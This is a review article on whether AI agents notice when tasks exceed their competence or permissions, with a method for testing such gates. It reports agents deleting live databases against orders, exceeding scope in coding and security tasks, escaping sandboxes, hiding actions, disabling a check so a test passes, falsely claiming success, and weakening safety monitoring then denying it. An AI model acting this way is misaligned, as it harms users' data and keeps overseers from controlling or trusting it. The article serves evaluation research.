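In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, some required none, and some had parts of both kinds. In one setting, the researchers measured recognition by asking the model to list the tools it would need, without using them. In the other, the model did the task, and the researchers recorded which tools it called.

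On the tasks that all required tools, Qwen3-235B without reasoning listed the right tools but used the wrong ones, or none, in 43.9% of cases, and did the reverse in 1.3%. The difference was 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the version that reasons before acting. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model act on a correct judgement.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B correctly identified only 8% of the tasks that required no tools. It answered that it needed tools almost regardless of the task, so its high accuracy on the tasks that did require them is weak evidence that it could detect its own limits.

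Reasoning also made the model use tools more often, whether or not it needed them. Its score for using the right tools rose from 57% to 97% on tasks that required them, but the share of tasks requiring no tools on which it used none fell from 45% to 19%. The model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but mostly it became more willing to call tools. That may still be worthwhile for an agent near the limit of its competence, since an unnecessary search usually does less harm than a made-up answer.

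In other models, reasoning widened the gap between what the model said and what it did. On tasks that required no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said that none were needed but used one anyway in 23% of cases without reasoning and 42% with it. The scoring makes such cases look worse than they were, since a model could use the wrong set of tools and still pass the task. On tasks where only some parts required tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning used exactly the right set only 37% of the time but passed 99% of the tasks.

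### Putting a price on the gap

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulated electronics importer to estimate how much better an agent would do if it acted well on what it knew, which neither of the other two studies shows. Each week for 26 weeks, an agent reads a dashboard, explains what it thinks is happening and places an order. It cannot see six conditions, including demand, port congestion and a supplier's health. Shipping by sea costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

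Deb and Krishnan compared the agent's total cost with two reference policies. The simpler one orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores all signs of trouble. The better one reads the same dashboard as the agent, updates the probability of each hidden condition every week, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. The agent's skill is

(cost of the simple policy − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple policy − cost of the better policy)

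In one scenario, the simple policy cost $9,101, the better one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude therefore captured $562 of the $2,169 in savings available from reading the dashboard well, a skill score of about 0.26. A score below zero means the agent would have done better to ignore the warnings.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Skill | Shortage in weeks when it named the problem | Shortage in weeks when it missed the problem |
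|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually within a week, yet two of them did worse than the policy that ignored every warning. When port congestion lasted for weeks and demand rose, 34% to 43% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis still ended in a shortage. These shortages don't necessarily mean the model failed to act on its diagnosis, since a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier. Shortages were also more common in weeks when the model named the problem than in weeks when it missed it, because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to fix.

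Some models ordered too little in response to a disruption, and others ordered too much. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port but counted 104 units stuck behind it as usable stock, stopped ordering by sea and had nothing to sell for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by flying in goods, fixing its freight rate for four weeks and ordering 80 more units. It already had 117 units on the way, and demand was about 20 a week. A gate that stopped the agent whenever it detected trouble would have made Claude's mistake worse.

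Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly at acting, not at working out the hidden state. The costs only partly support this. The better policy uses the true probabilities that each problem will start, continue or end, while the models got only a description in words. An agent can correctly identify port congestion without knowing how long it is likely to last, and the right order to place depends on that. The detection score also has no penalty for false alarms, so a model that named all six problems every week would score 100%. Some apparent failures to act may therefore be failures to judge how serious a problem was, or whether it was real.

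### When an agent doesn't notice

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, suggest a simpler explanation: agents lack the self-model they would need to recognise reliably when a task is beyond them. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break agents that ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with email accounts and permission to run commands. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. One agent was supposed to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported success when the system's state showed that they had failed.

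It is hard to say that the agent in such cases knew better and acted anyway, because it gave no sign of knowing. The cases also show that these failures happen outside benchmarks. But the researchers were looking for failures, and eleven case studies can't show how common each kind is. The agents also very readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. So they could hand a task back, but they did not reliably do so when it exceeded their competence.

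Which explanation fits better seems to depend on how visible the problem is. In *STOCKTAKE*, the models failed to name only 12% to 16% of the hidden problems, so failure to notice can explain little of the cost. In *AGENTABSTAIN*'s runtime scenarios, failure to notice explains at least the 26% of failures where the agent never reached the evidence, and possibly many of the others. Gu and colleagues used single questions with missing information, and in about two-thirds of one model's failures, its reasoning showed no sign that it had recognized the problem.

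Differences between the scenarios in *AGENTABSTAIN* also favour the simpler explanation. On tasks whose normal version it could complete, GPT-5 abstained every time a tool failed, but only 38% of the time when two sources disagreed. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 96% and 53%. A failed tool usually returns an error message, whereas an agent has to compare two results to find a contradiction. If agents simply put finishing the task first, they should have continued in both cases. The comparison isn't perfect, because a failed tool also leaves the agent with fewer ways to continue.

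Each explanation therefore seems to account for a substantial share of failures, though no study has yet conclusively measured how large each share is. An agent that doesn't notice a contradiction needs better checks, while one that notices and continues needs a rule that makes it stop.

### Giving an agent permission to quit

The easiest way to give an agent a rule for quitting is to add a few lines to its prompt. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with missing or ambiguous details, using a language model to simulate the tools. It compared three prompts: an ordinary one, one that told the agent it could quit at any time, and one that told it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

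The bare option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the explicit instruction raised it by 0.39. In one task, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the bare option, the agent recognises the ambiguity, reasons that it must finish the task to be helpful, and sends everything to the first address. With the explicit instruction, it stops and asks which address to use.

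This is good evidence that some agents have a usable signal but need an instruction to act on it. The instruction worked better for some agents than others. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23, while three Llama models quit fewer than 9% and hardly improved. GPT-5 began with the highest score, 1.80, and reached 2.13 while quitting only 12%, which suggests that stronger models may need to quit less often.

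Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, but the scoring instructions award 2 of the 3 points for helpfulness to an agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task for good reason, so the small drop doesn't mean the agents completed almost as many tasks. Unlike those in *AGENTABSTAIN*, the tasks also had no safe, fully specified counterparts, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. An instruction to quit whenever harm can't be ruled out is very strict, and Wagner's experiment with false premises showed that a prompt can easily increase objections without making them more accurate.

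### Intervening when uncertainty is high

Software outside the agent can instead monitor its uncertainty and intervene when needed. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) call this steering in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They mean adding a message to the agent's context, not changing its activations. The message might criticise the agent's work, prompt it to reflect on its goal, supply a stronger model's next action or warn about common mistakes.

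The researchers recorded 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents on coding, household and shopping tasks. They then went back to every step except the last, added each kind of message in turn and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, so they could compare what happened with and without an intervention at each point.

On the coding tasks, uncertainty over a whole run helped predict failure, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. Uncertainty at individual steps was a poor guide to when an intervention would help. Within failed runs, even the best measure's ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by how much intervening would help. The most uncertain step may come after the damage is done, or when the agent would have recovered by itself.

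Interventions also harmed runs that were going well. When made at a random step of a successful coding run, they lowered the average completion rate by up to 0.14 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.32 for Qwen3.6 35B. Some of this drop is due to chance, because an agent that repeats the rest of a task may fail the second time even without an intervention. Intervening in every run, at a step chosen using other runs, lowered Qwen's performance by 9.9 percentage points.

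Qwen completed 65.5% of the coding tasks unaided. If intervening in a successful run lowers completion by 0.32 on average, then intervening in all of them lowers overall completion by 0.655 × 0.32, or about 21 percentage points. To offset that loss, the interventions would have to rescue 61% of the failing runs. If they occurred in only a tenth of the successful runs, rescuing about 6% of the failing ones would be enough.

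The researchers therefore limited how many successful runs their software could disturb. They trained it on the alternative endings to use 14 measures of uncertainty to estimate the benefit of intervening at each step. It intervened only when the estimate exceeded a threshold, which they chose so that the software would affect 5% to 30% of the successful training runs.

The method improved results in all 12 combinations of agent, task and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Two gains by Qwen on household tasks, of 25.9 and 18.6 points, raised that average considerably, and the median gain was about 5 points. The method requires the agent's token probabilities and thousands of repeated runs for training. Because the benchmarks reward only completed tasks, the software learned to rescue failing runs, not to recognise those that the agent should abandon.

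Six of the 12 results come from a version that waits until the run is over, then returns to an earlier step and tries again. That works in a simulation, but not once an agent has done something irreversible. The other version intervenes during the run, and its gains averaged 6.9 points.

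## Agents that act outside what they were permitted to do

Measures of uncertainty are little help when the limit is one of permission. A user may state the limit, for example by telling the agent not to change any customer records, or leave it unstated, so that the agent has to work out from the task which files it may delete. An operator may also set a limit through the purpose of the deployment, so a booking assistant should decline to give medical advice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to answer questions about configuration on a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer may breach regulations or professional rules.

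How much an agent could have known when it overstepped a limit depends on the kind of limit. If the limit was stated, it is in the transcript, so the agent received the words, though it may not have connected them with what it was about to do. If the limit was unstated, the agent may just have guessed wrongly what the user wanted. If the limit comes from the agent's purpose, the agent knows its job but has to decide whether each request is part of it.

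### Assistants with a single purpose

*OffTopicEval* tests this last decision with 21 assistants. Lei and colleagues gave each assistant a system prompt listing what it should handle and what it must refuse. They then asked it 50 questions within its job, 3,351 exam questions outside its job, and the same exam questions reworded to look as if they were part of its job. The table shows the English results for some of the models.

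| Model | Answered questions within its purpose | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
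| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them already did well. Qwen3 235B is more typical. It refused nearly every plain question, so it could apply the limit, but it answered most of the same questions when they were disguised. The model may not have recognised the disguised questions as off-topic, or it may have recognised them and answered anyway. We can't tell which from refusal rates alone.

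A second experiment gives better evidence. Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's message telling the model to focus on its system prompt. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 85.4% of the disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still answered 98.3% of the legitimate ones. The added line contained no information about the question or the rules, so the model must already have had what it needed to tell the two kinds apart. Whether it had done so before the reminder has to be inferred, as it did when Aggarwal's models classified a question before deciding whether to forecast.

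The same reminder helped Gemma 3 27B much less. The model refused 69.3% of the disguised questions, up from 18.2%, but also 62.9% of the legitimate ones, up from 26.3%. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect either. It raised Qwen3 30B's refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 93%, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 46% to 6%.

The limit also weakened after a single failure. A human-resources assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one earlier in the conversation, even though the system prompt hadn't changed. The model seems to have weighed the prohibition against the rest of the conversation, when a prohibition should rule an action out before any weighing.

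Lei and colleagues also briefly examined the activations of three small models. They recorded activations under the real system prompt and under an inverted one that told the assistant to refuse the questions it was meant to answer, then steered the models with the difference. In a banking assistant built on Qwen3 4B, refusals of disguised questions rose from 24% to 45%. But the best setting for Qwen added this direction, while the best one for Ministral 8B subtracted it, so the direction can't have represented obedience to the rules in both. The experiment shows that steering can increase refusals, but not that a model had registered the prohibition.

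A model's activations contain information about a text's topic. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a detector that learned which features in Google's Gemma 2 tend to follow one another from layer to layer on text from one domain. The detector separated that domain from others with an average AUROC of about 0.92. The domain was defined by a dataset, not by an instruction to the model, so the signal reflects what a text is about and not whether anyone has forbidden the topic. A model could represent a question as medical without representing medicine as off limits.

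Developers can also train a model on the limit itself. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) did this for a topic that is only partly forbidden and tested the result on 1,539 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Wrongful refusals fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell from 92% to 88%. The gap between the two rates grew from 59 to 84 percentage points, which a general change in willingness to refuse would not explain. When the training used only harmful political requests, the strongest version gave almost no unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests on a separate test rose from 2% to 74%.

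Another option is to have a separate model check whether a message is in scope before the main model answers. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which helps scientists submit protein structures to a public archive, first has a language model classify each message as on-topic or off-topic, so the main system never has to decide how to handle an obvious sales pitch. An out-of-scope question that looks like part of the job could still get past the classifier, which now has to recognize such questions in place of the main system.

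### Limits the user leaves unstated

Coding agents usually have a broader job and fewer written rules. *Overeager Coding Agents*, the source of the example about the directory with the old backup, tests four coding products and six models on 500 such scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. Every scenario can be completed without overstepping. Qu and colleagues recorded the agents' commands and file changes and used fixed rules to decide whether any were out of scope.

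They first tested 76 scenarios in two versions, which were identical except that only one included a block of text stating what the user consented to.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the limit stated | Overstepped with the statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model running in Anthropic's software, showed the largest relative change, from none of the 76 scenarios to 13. Claude's own model changed somewhat less. Only the statement differed, so this is close to the comparison that the definition of a gate requires. The written limit affected the agents' behavior in these scenarios, so they must have registered the words in some form.

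Qu and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that a written scope lets agents match text instead of inferring boundaries, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A contractor who understood limits well would also make fewer mistakes with a written list, because the list contains information that the job description lacks. An agent that spared the items on a list but destroyed similar items missing from it would be better evidence of text matching.

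The effect was also much smaller in the full benchmark. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of those scenarios with no stated limit, 12.2% with a hint in a project file, and 11.8% with an explicit statement of the limit. These differences could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, because the full benchmark also varies the prompt's style, the number of files and other features. But varying other features independently doesn't by itself shrink an average effect. More likely, the explicit statement matters a lot in the hand-picked scenarios and little in most others. The results on the smaller set were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax's rate was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

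The 11.8% matters more for the question of recognition because in those runs the agent overstepped an explicit limit in its prompt. The same happened when OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted an entire folder containing a file marked "do not delete". The benchmark records actions but not how the model interpreted the limit, so it's unknown whether the agent had registered the warning when it acted.

Some of the recorded violations are debatable. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25, while two human annotators flagged 15 and 19. The rules' verdicts differed from the annotators' in only one type of scenario, so the ranking of products is probably sound even if some of the rates are too high.

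One transcript offers only weak, indirect evidence that an agent knowingly committed a violation. A user asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to make a failing test pass. The agent disabled a security check and reported this as a fix. Qu and colleagues call the report a rationalisation of a strategic choice. But the check was already broken in a way that blocked everyone, and the published report also fits an agent that sincerely misunderstood what needed repairing.

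### Products that ask before continuing

The largest differences in the benchmark were between products, not models. The table shows how often each combination of product and model overstepped in the 500 scenarios.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
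| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the other three products, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate. Any account of the model's "knowledge" of what it is permitted to do therefore has to explain why the surrounding software makes so much difference.

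Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates to the way OpenHands asks before continuing. The experiment provides little support for this explanation, though it is plausible. OpenHands is the only product in that group, and the researchers switched off its confirmation requests so that it could run unattended, as they did with the other products. The low rates could also come from differences in its built-in instructions, its tools or the way it decides that it has finished. OpenHands also had twice as long as the others for each task.

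The argument for asking for approval is stronger than this evidence for it. If software blocks an action until a person approves it, the safeguard works even when the model fails to detect that the action is out of scope. But it relies on the person paying attention. Suppose an agent makes ten changes in each task, and one of them is out of scope in 12% of tasks. Confirming every change would take about 83 questions for each violation, and someone who has approved 82 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Asking only before changes that can't be undone would reduce the number of questions and keep the most important ones.

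### When the permitted route leads nowhere

In most of these coding tasks, the agent can finish the job without breaking the limit. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks they can't finish that way. In each of its 30 simulated security tests, a client asks an agent to check a website for a weakness. The agent has to recover a secret code, but the client's instructions forbid every action that would reveal it. In one task, the agent has to find out whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, without changing any ticket's owner or status. An agent that respects the limit has to stop and report that it couldn't get the code.

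Eight models each attempted every task three times without a limit and six times with a limit. The runs without a limit show whether a model can get the code at all.

Grading the 1,440 runs with a limit took two steps. If the agent handed in the right code, it must have broken the limit, because no permitted action reveals the code. This proved 227 violations. But an agent can also break the limit and come away with nothing, or find the code and not hand it in. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore read the full record of every other run and decided whether any action was out of scope, which added 331 violations. If *m* is the proved share and *q* is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flags, the estimated violation rate is

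*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

For Claude Opus 4.8, *m* was 9.4% and *q* was 22.7%, so the estimate is 9.4% + 0.906 × 22.7%, or 30.0%.

| Model | Got the code with no limit | Proved violations | Estimated violations | Estimate corrected for the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% | 52.7% |
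| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% | 33.1% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 16.5% |

The estimates, from 13.3% to 65.6%, are an upper bound on what these agents would do in similar work where a permitted route exists, because an agent with such a route would often take it. The judge also flags too many runs. A security expert who didn't know the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 runs in which the agent hadn't handed in the code, 50 flagged and 50 not. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the others, so 14 of the flags were wrong. The last column corrects for these false positives.

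The bound doesn't extend to every kind of work, because all 30 tasks are about web security. The tasks also resemble hacking contests, so a model that suspects a test might be more careful or less careful than it would be with a real client.

The stated limit cut the rate at which Opus 4.8 handed in the code from 81.1% to 9.4%, a reduction of 88%. The reduction was 55% for Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Trinity, though Trinity succeeded so rarely that its figure is very uncertain. By these figures, Trinity responded less to the limit than Opus did, and it has the lowest violation rate in the table mostly because it could seldom get the code at all.

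Caldwell and colleagues wrote each limit both as a short casual message and as a formal document with rules of engagement. Across all the models, violation rates for the two versions differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 broke the casually worded limits 11 points more often, but some other models broke the formal ones more often, and 30 tasks are too few to establish a pattern for any one model.

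When Sonnet 4.6 was given a written limit, it overstepped in 3.9% of the paired coding scenarios, which offered a permitted way to finish, and in about two-thirds of the security tests, which did not. The comparison is loose because the tasks and software were different. But it suggests that a model can read a limit and follow it when it can still finish the task, yet treat the limit as one consideration among several when following it would prevent the model from finishing.

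*ScopeBench* also contains some direct signs that agents recognised they were out of scope. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by breaking the limit but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the agent recognises that it has gone out of scope, then looks for a permitted alternative until its turns run out. In those runs, recognition came after the forbidden action, so the signal stopped the agent from submitting the code but not from obtaining it. In others among the 46, the agent may just have run out of turns. In some runs on the helpdesk task, an agent found the forbidden route and stopped without using it, as an agent with a working gate would.

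### Developers' own tests

The companies that build these models can examine more than outside researchers can, including the models' written reasoning and activations. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes incidents in which it took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model also appeared to hide what they had done.

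Hiding an action is better evidence of recognition than the action itself, because an agent that didn't know it had exceeded its permissions would have no reason to hide what it did. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in the model during such behaviour. This is the nearest thing to evidence from activations that a model had registered a prohibition, but it's still an inference. Researchers infer what a feature represents from when it is active, and a concealment feature would be active during a cover-up whether the model had recognised the limit before its first forbidden step or only afterwards. Activity alone also doesn't show that the feature influenced the action.

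For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The company judged that in these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model read files outside the environment it was confined to, which Anthropic rated as low severity. A model trying to finish a task could either know about a limit or overlook it, so it is unknown whether Mythos 5.1 recognized that it was acting outside its limits.

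Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that it was less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement also matters to ordinary users, because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

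The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour between versions, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model. The newer version may recognise the limit more often, or it may recognise it as often as before but obey it more reliably. Its outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so part of the fall may not carry over to ordinary use.

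### Incidents, and what agents write afterwards

Agents have also overstepped their permissions in ordinary use, causing serious damage. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in a live database. Fortune reported that the user had ordered a freeze on changes. Qu and colleagues recount that in 2026 a Claude-based agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups stored beside it. Nobody was asked to confirm the deletion. Requiring approval would have given someone a chance to stop it, whether or not the model recognised that it was overstepping.

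*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government didn't learn of it until September. It is unknown whether the agent had registered that it lacked permission. OpenAI also described two cases in October 2026 in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

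After deleting data, the Replit agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure" and acknowledged that it had gone against its instructions. Such confessions are weak evidence that an agent knew what it was doing when it acted, though people often cite them as proof. By the time the agent wrote this one, the transcript contained the order to freeze changes, the deletion and an upset user asking for an explanation. A model that had never connected the order with the deletion could produce the same confession by rereading the conversation. The agent also wrongly told the user that the data couldn't be restored.

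A model's account of its own conduct can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knew were false when a system prompt asked it to. The OpenAI case shows that a model's denial is no more reliable than its confession.

Text that the agent wrote before it acted is much better evidence, because the outcome can't have influenced it. In the *AGENTABSTAIN* run with the confidentiality label, GPT-5.4 wrote out the prohibition before violating it. The public accounts of the Replit and PocketOS deletions rest mainly on what the agents did and what people learned afterwards, so we don't know whether either agent recognized at the moment of deletion that it was acting outside its permissions.

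## How to test a system for a working gate

A developer can learn more from testing before release than from incident records afterwards. The developer measures the system's out-of-scope signal and its action separately, then changes the signal to see whether the action changes too. Most of this requires only sending text to the system and logging what it does.

### Building the pairs

A team should start with ordinary tasks from the system's job and, as in *AGENTABSTAIN*, write a second version of each with one detail changed so that the system should stop. To test a limit of competence, the team might remove an account number or make two dates contradict each other. To test a limit of permission, it can change a single sentence that allows or forbids an action. Some problems, such as a search that finds nothing, should appear only after the system has begun the task.

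Someone then has to confirm that a good agent could complete the first version and should stop on the second. Liu and colleagues ran the intended tool calls for every task agents were supposed to complete, and rejected the pair if those calls failed. Three annotators later rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

Pairs made without such a check can be much worse. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, automatically deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations to test whether four models would detect the gap. Afrasyab then audited 33 of the shortened prompts and judged 14 still answerable. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that didn't call for clinical caution. Answering these prompts was not necessarily a mistake.

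Removing a known answer avoids much of the problem. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options for several questions about one passage into a single list, then deleted the right answers to some questions. They knew which questions no longer had an answer, so nobody had to judge the responses.

### Reading the signal and recording the action

Just before the first irreversible action, the team copies the conversation and asks the copy whether it can complete the task as instructed. It then discards the copy and lets the original continue without the question, because asking for a judgement often changes what a system does next. The question should have the same neutral wording for both versions of a task and come before any mention of an option to abstain, since a system that has already decided to stop may report doubt to match. With an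 agent, the team can repeat this after every tool result to find out whether the warning arrived in time.

The copy's answer shows that the system could make the judgement, but not that the original had made it. A team with access to activations can get better evidence by running a probe on the original. Output probabilities are a partial substitute if the provider returns them.

Aggarwal made this kind of comparison with six open-weight models, which reported how much better than chance they expected their predictions to be. With the best threshold, that figure separated answerable questions from unpredictable ones with 83.7% accuracy. The models' own decisions to answer or decline were right only 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% if requests for a search are excluded. Using the best threshold slightly overstates the signal's accuracy, but the signal seems to have contained information that the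 models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

The team should use the tool log, not the reply, to determine what the system did. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the language model that judged the replies accepted all 115 false claims that a system had held back, while the check on tool calls caught 98 of them.

Software can also misread a decision. One of Aggarwal's trained models had started using a different label for its decision line. A program that accepted only the expected label couldn't read 13.2% of the model's responses, compared with 0.5% for a program that also accepted equivalent labels.

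Some responses, such as a pointless search, are neither a commitment nor a refusal, and the team should decide how to score them before seeing the results. On three topics, the 12 larger models in Aggarwal's study scored 0.27 to 0.45 when a pointless search counted as a failure to decline, and 0.36 to 0.62 when it counted as a refusal.

### An invented audit

Suppose a team runs 200 pairs, so the system faces 200 out-of-scope and 200 in-scope tasks. The signal is present if the discarded copy answered that it couldn't complete the task as instructed. All the figures are invented.

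| Out-of-scope tasks | System stopped | System went ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Signal absent | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The system also stops on 10 of the 200 in-scope tasks. It therefore stops on 47% of the tasks where it should and 5% of those where it shouldn't. The difference is the combined score that Aggarwal used, called Youden's J after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

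*J* = *P*(stop | out of scope) − *P*(stop | in scope) = 0.47 − 0.05 = 0.42

*J* does not depend on how common out-of-scope tasks are. If they make up 1% of real work, then in 10,000 tasks this system would stop correctly 47 times and wrongly 495 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed stop is compared with a wrong one.

The signal was present in 90 of the 106 failures, so better detection alone could fix at most 16 and would probably fix fewer. If the system still stopped on only half of the tasks where the signal was present, detecting the remaining 20 tasks would produce about 10 stops instead of 4. Making the system stop whenever the signal is present could fix up to 90 failures.

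Software that stopped the system at every signal would be worthwhile only if the signal is usually absent from in-scope tasks, so the team has to record it there too. If the signal appears on 20 of the 200 in-scope tasks, the software would have a *J* of 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80. If it appears on 120, the software would score 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30, which is worse than the system does by itself. The 90 failures would then also be poor evidence that the system had detected it was out of scope, because the signal also appears on most of the tasks it can do.

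### What policies without judgement would score

A score means little until the team knows what a system with no understanding of the tasks would get.

| Policy | *J* | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 0% |
| Always act | 0 | 0% |
| Stop at random with probability *p* | 0 on average | *p*(1 − *p*) on average, at most 25% |
| Stop at a keyword that appears only in out-of-scope versions | 1 | 100% |

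The invented system handles between 84 and 94 of the 200 pairs correctly (42% to 47%), assuming it completes the in-scope tasks it attempts. The exact number depends on how many of its 10 wrong stops fall in pairs where it also stopped correctly.

A model can do well on some other scores by giving the same response to every question. Aggarwal had planned to judge training by the percentage of right decisions minus the percentage of wrong ones, with 42 as the score to beat. Aggarwal dropped this measure because the final test had 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that declined everything would have scored 75 − 25, or 50. Accuracy on the answerable stock questions had a similar weakness, because always answering "no" would have been right 72.5% of the time.

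The keyword policy is the most dangerous because it gets a perfect score. Pairing alone doesn't prevent this, since the one detail that differs may always involve the same word. To check, the team can train a simple classifier on word counts, as Wagner did. If it can tell the two versions apart, the team should describe each kind of flaw in several ways and use the same words harmlessly in some in-scope versions. A cue such as an error message can stay in the test because it is also a good reason to stop in real use, but the word "will" is not.

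### Varying the signal

In the invented audit, the system stopped on 50% of out-of-scope tasks when the signal was present and on 20% when it was absent, but something other than the signal could have caused the difference.

Suppose 90 of the 180 tasks with the signal also produced an error message, and none of the other 110 out-of-scope tasks did. Suppose also that the system ignores the signal, and stops on 80% of tasks with an error message and 20% of those without one. It would then stop on 90 of the 180 tasks with the signal (72 with an error message and 18 without) and 4 of the 20 tasks without the signal. These totals match the table, even though the signal has no effect.

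To test whether a signal gates the system's action, the team has to change the signal while keeping the task the same. A team without access to activations can insert a written verdict just before the decision. It runs each version of every task twice, once with a statement that the system can complete the task and once with a statement that it can't. If the system stops after the negative verdict and continues after the positive one on every version, a written verdict gates its action. This doesn't show that the system would form such a verdict unprompted.

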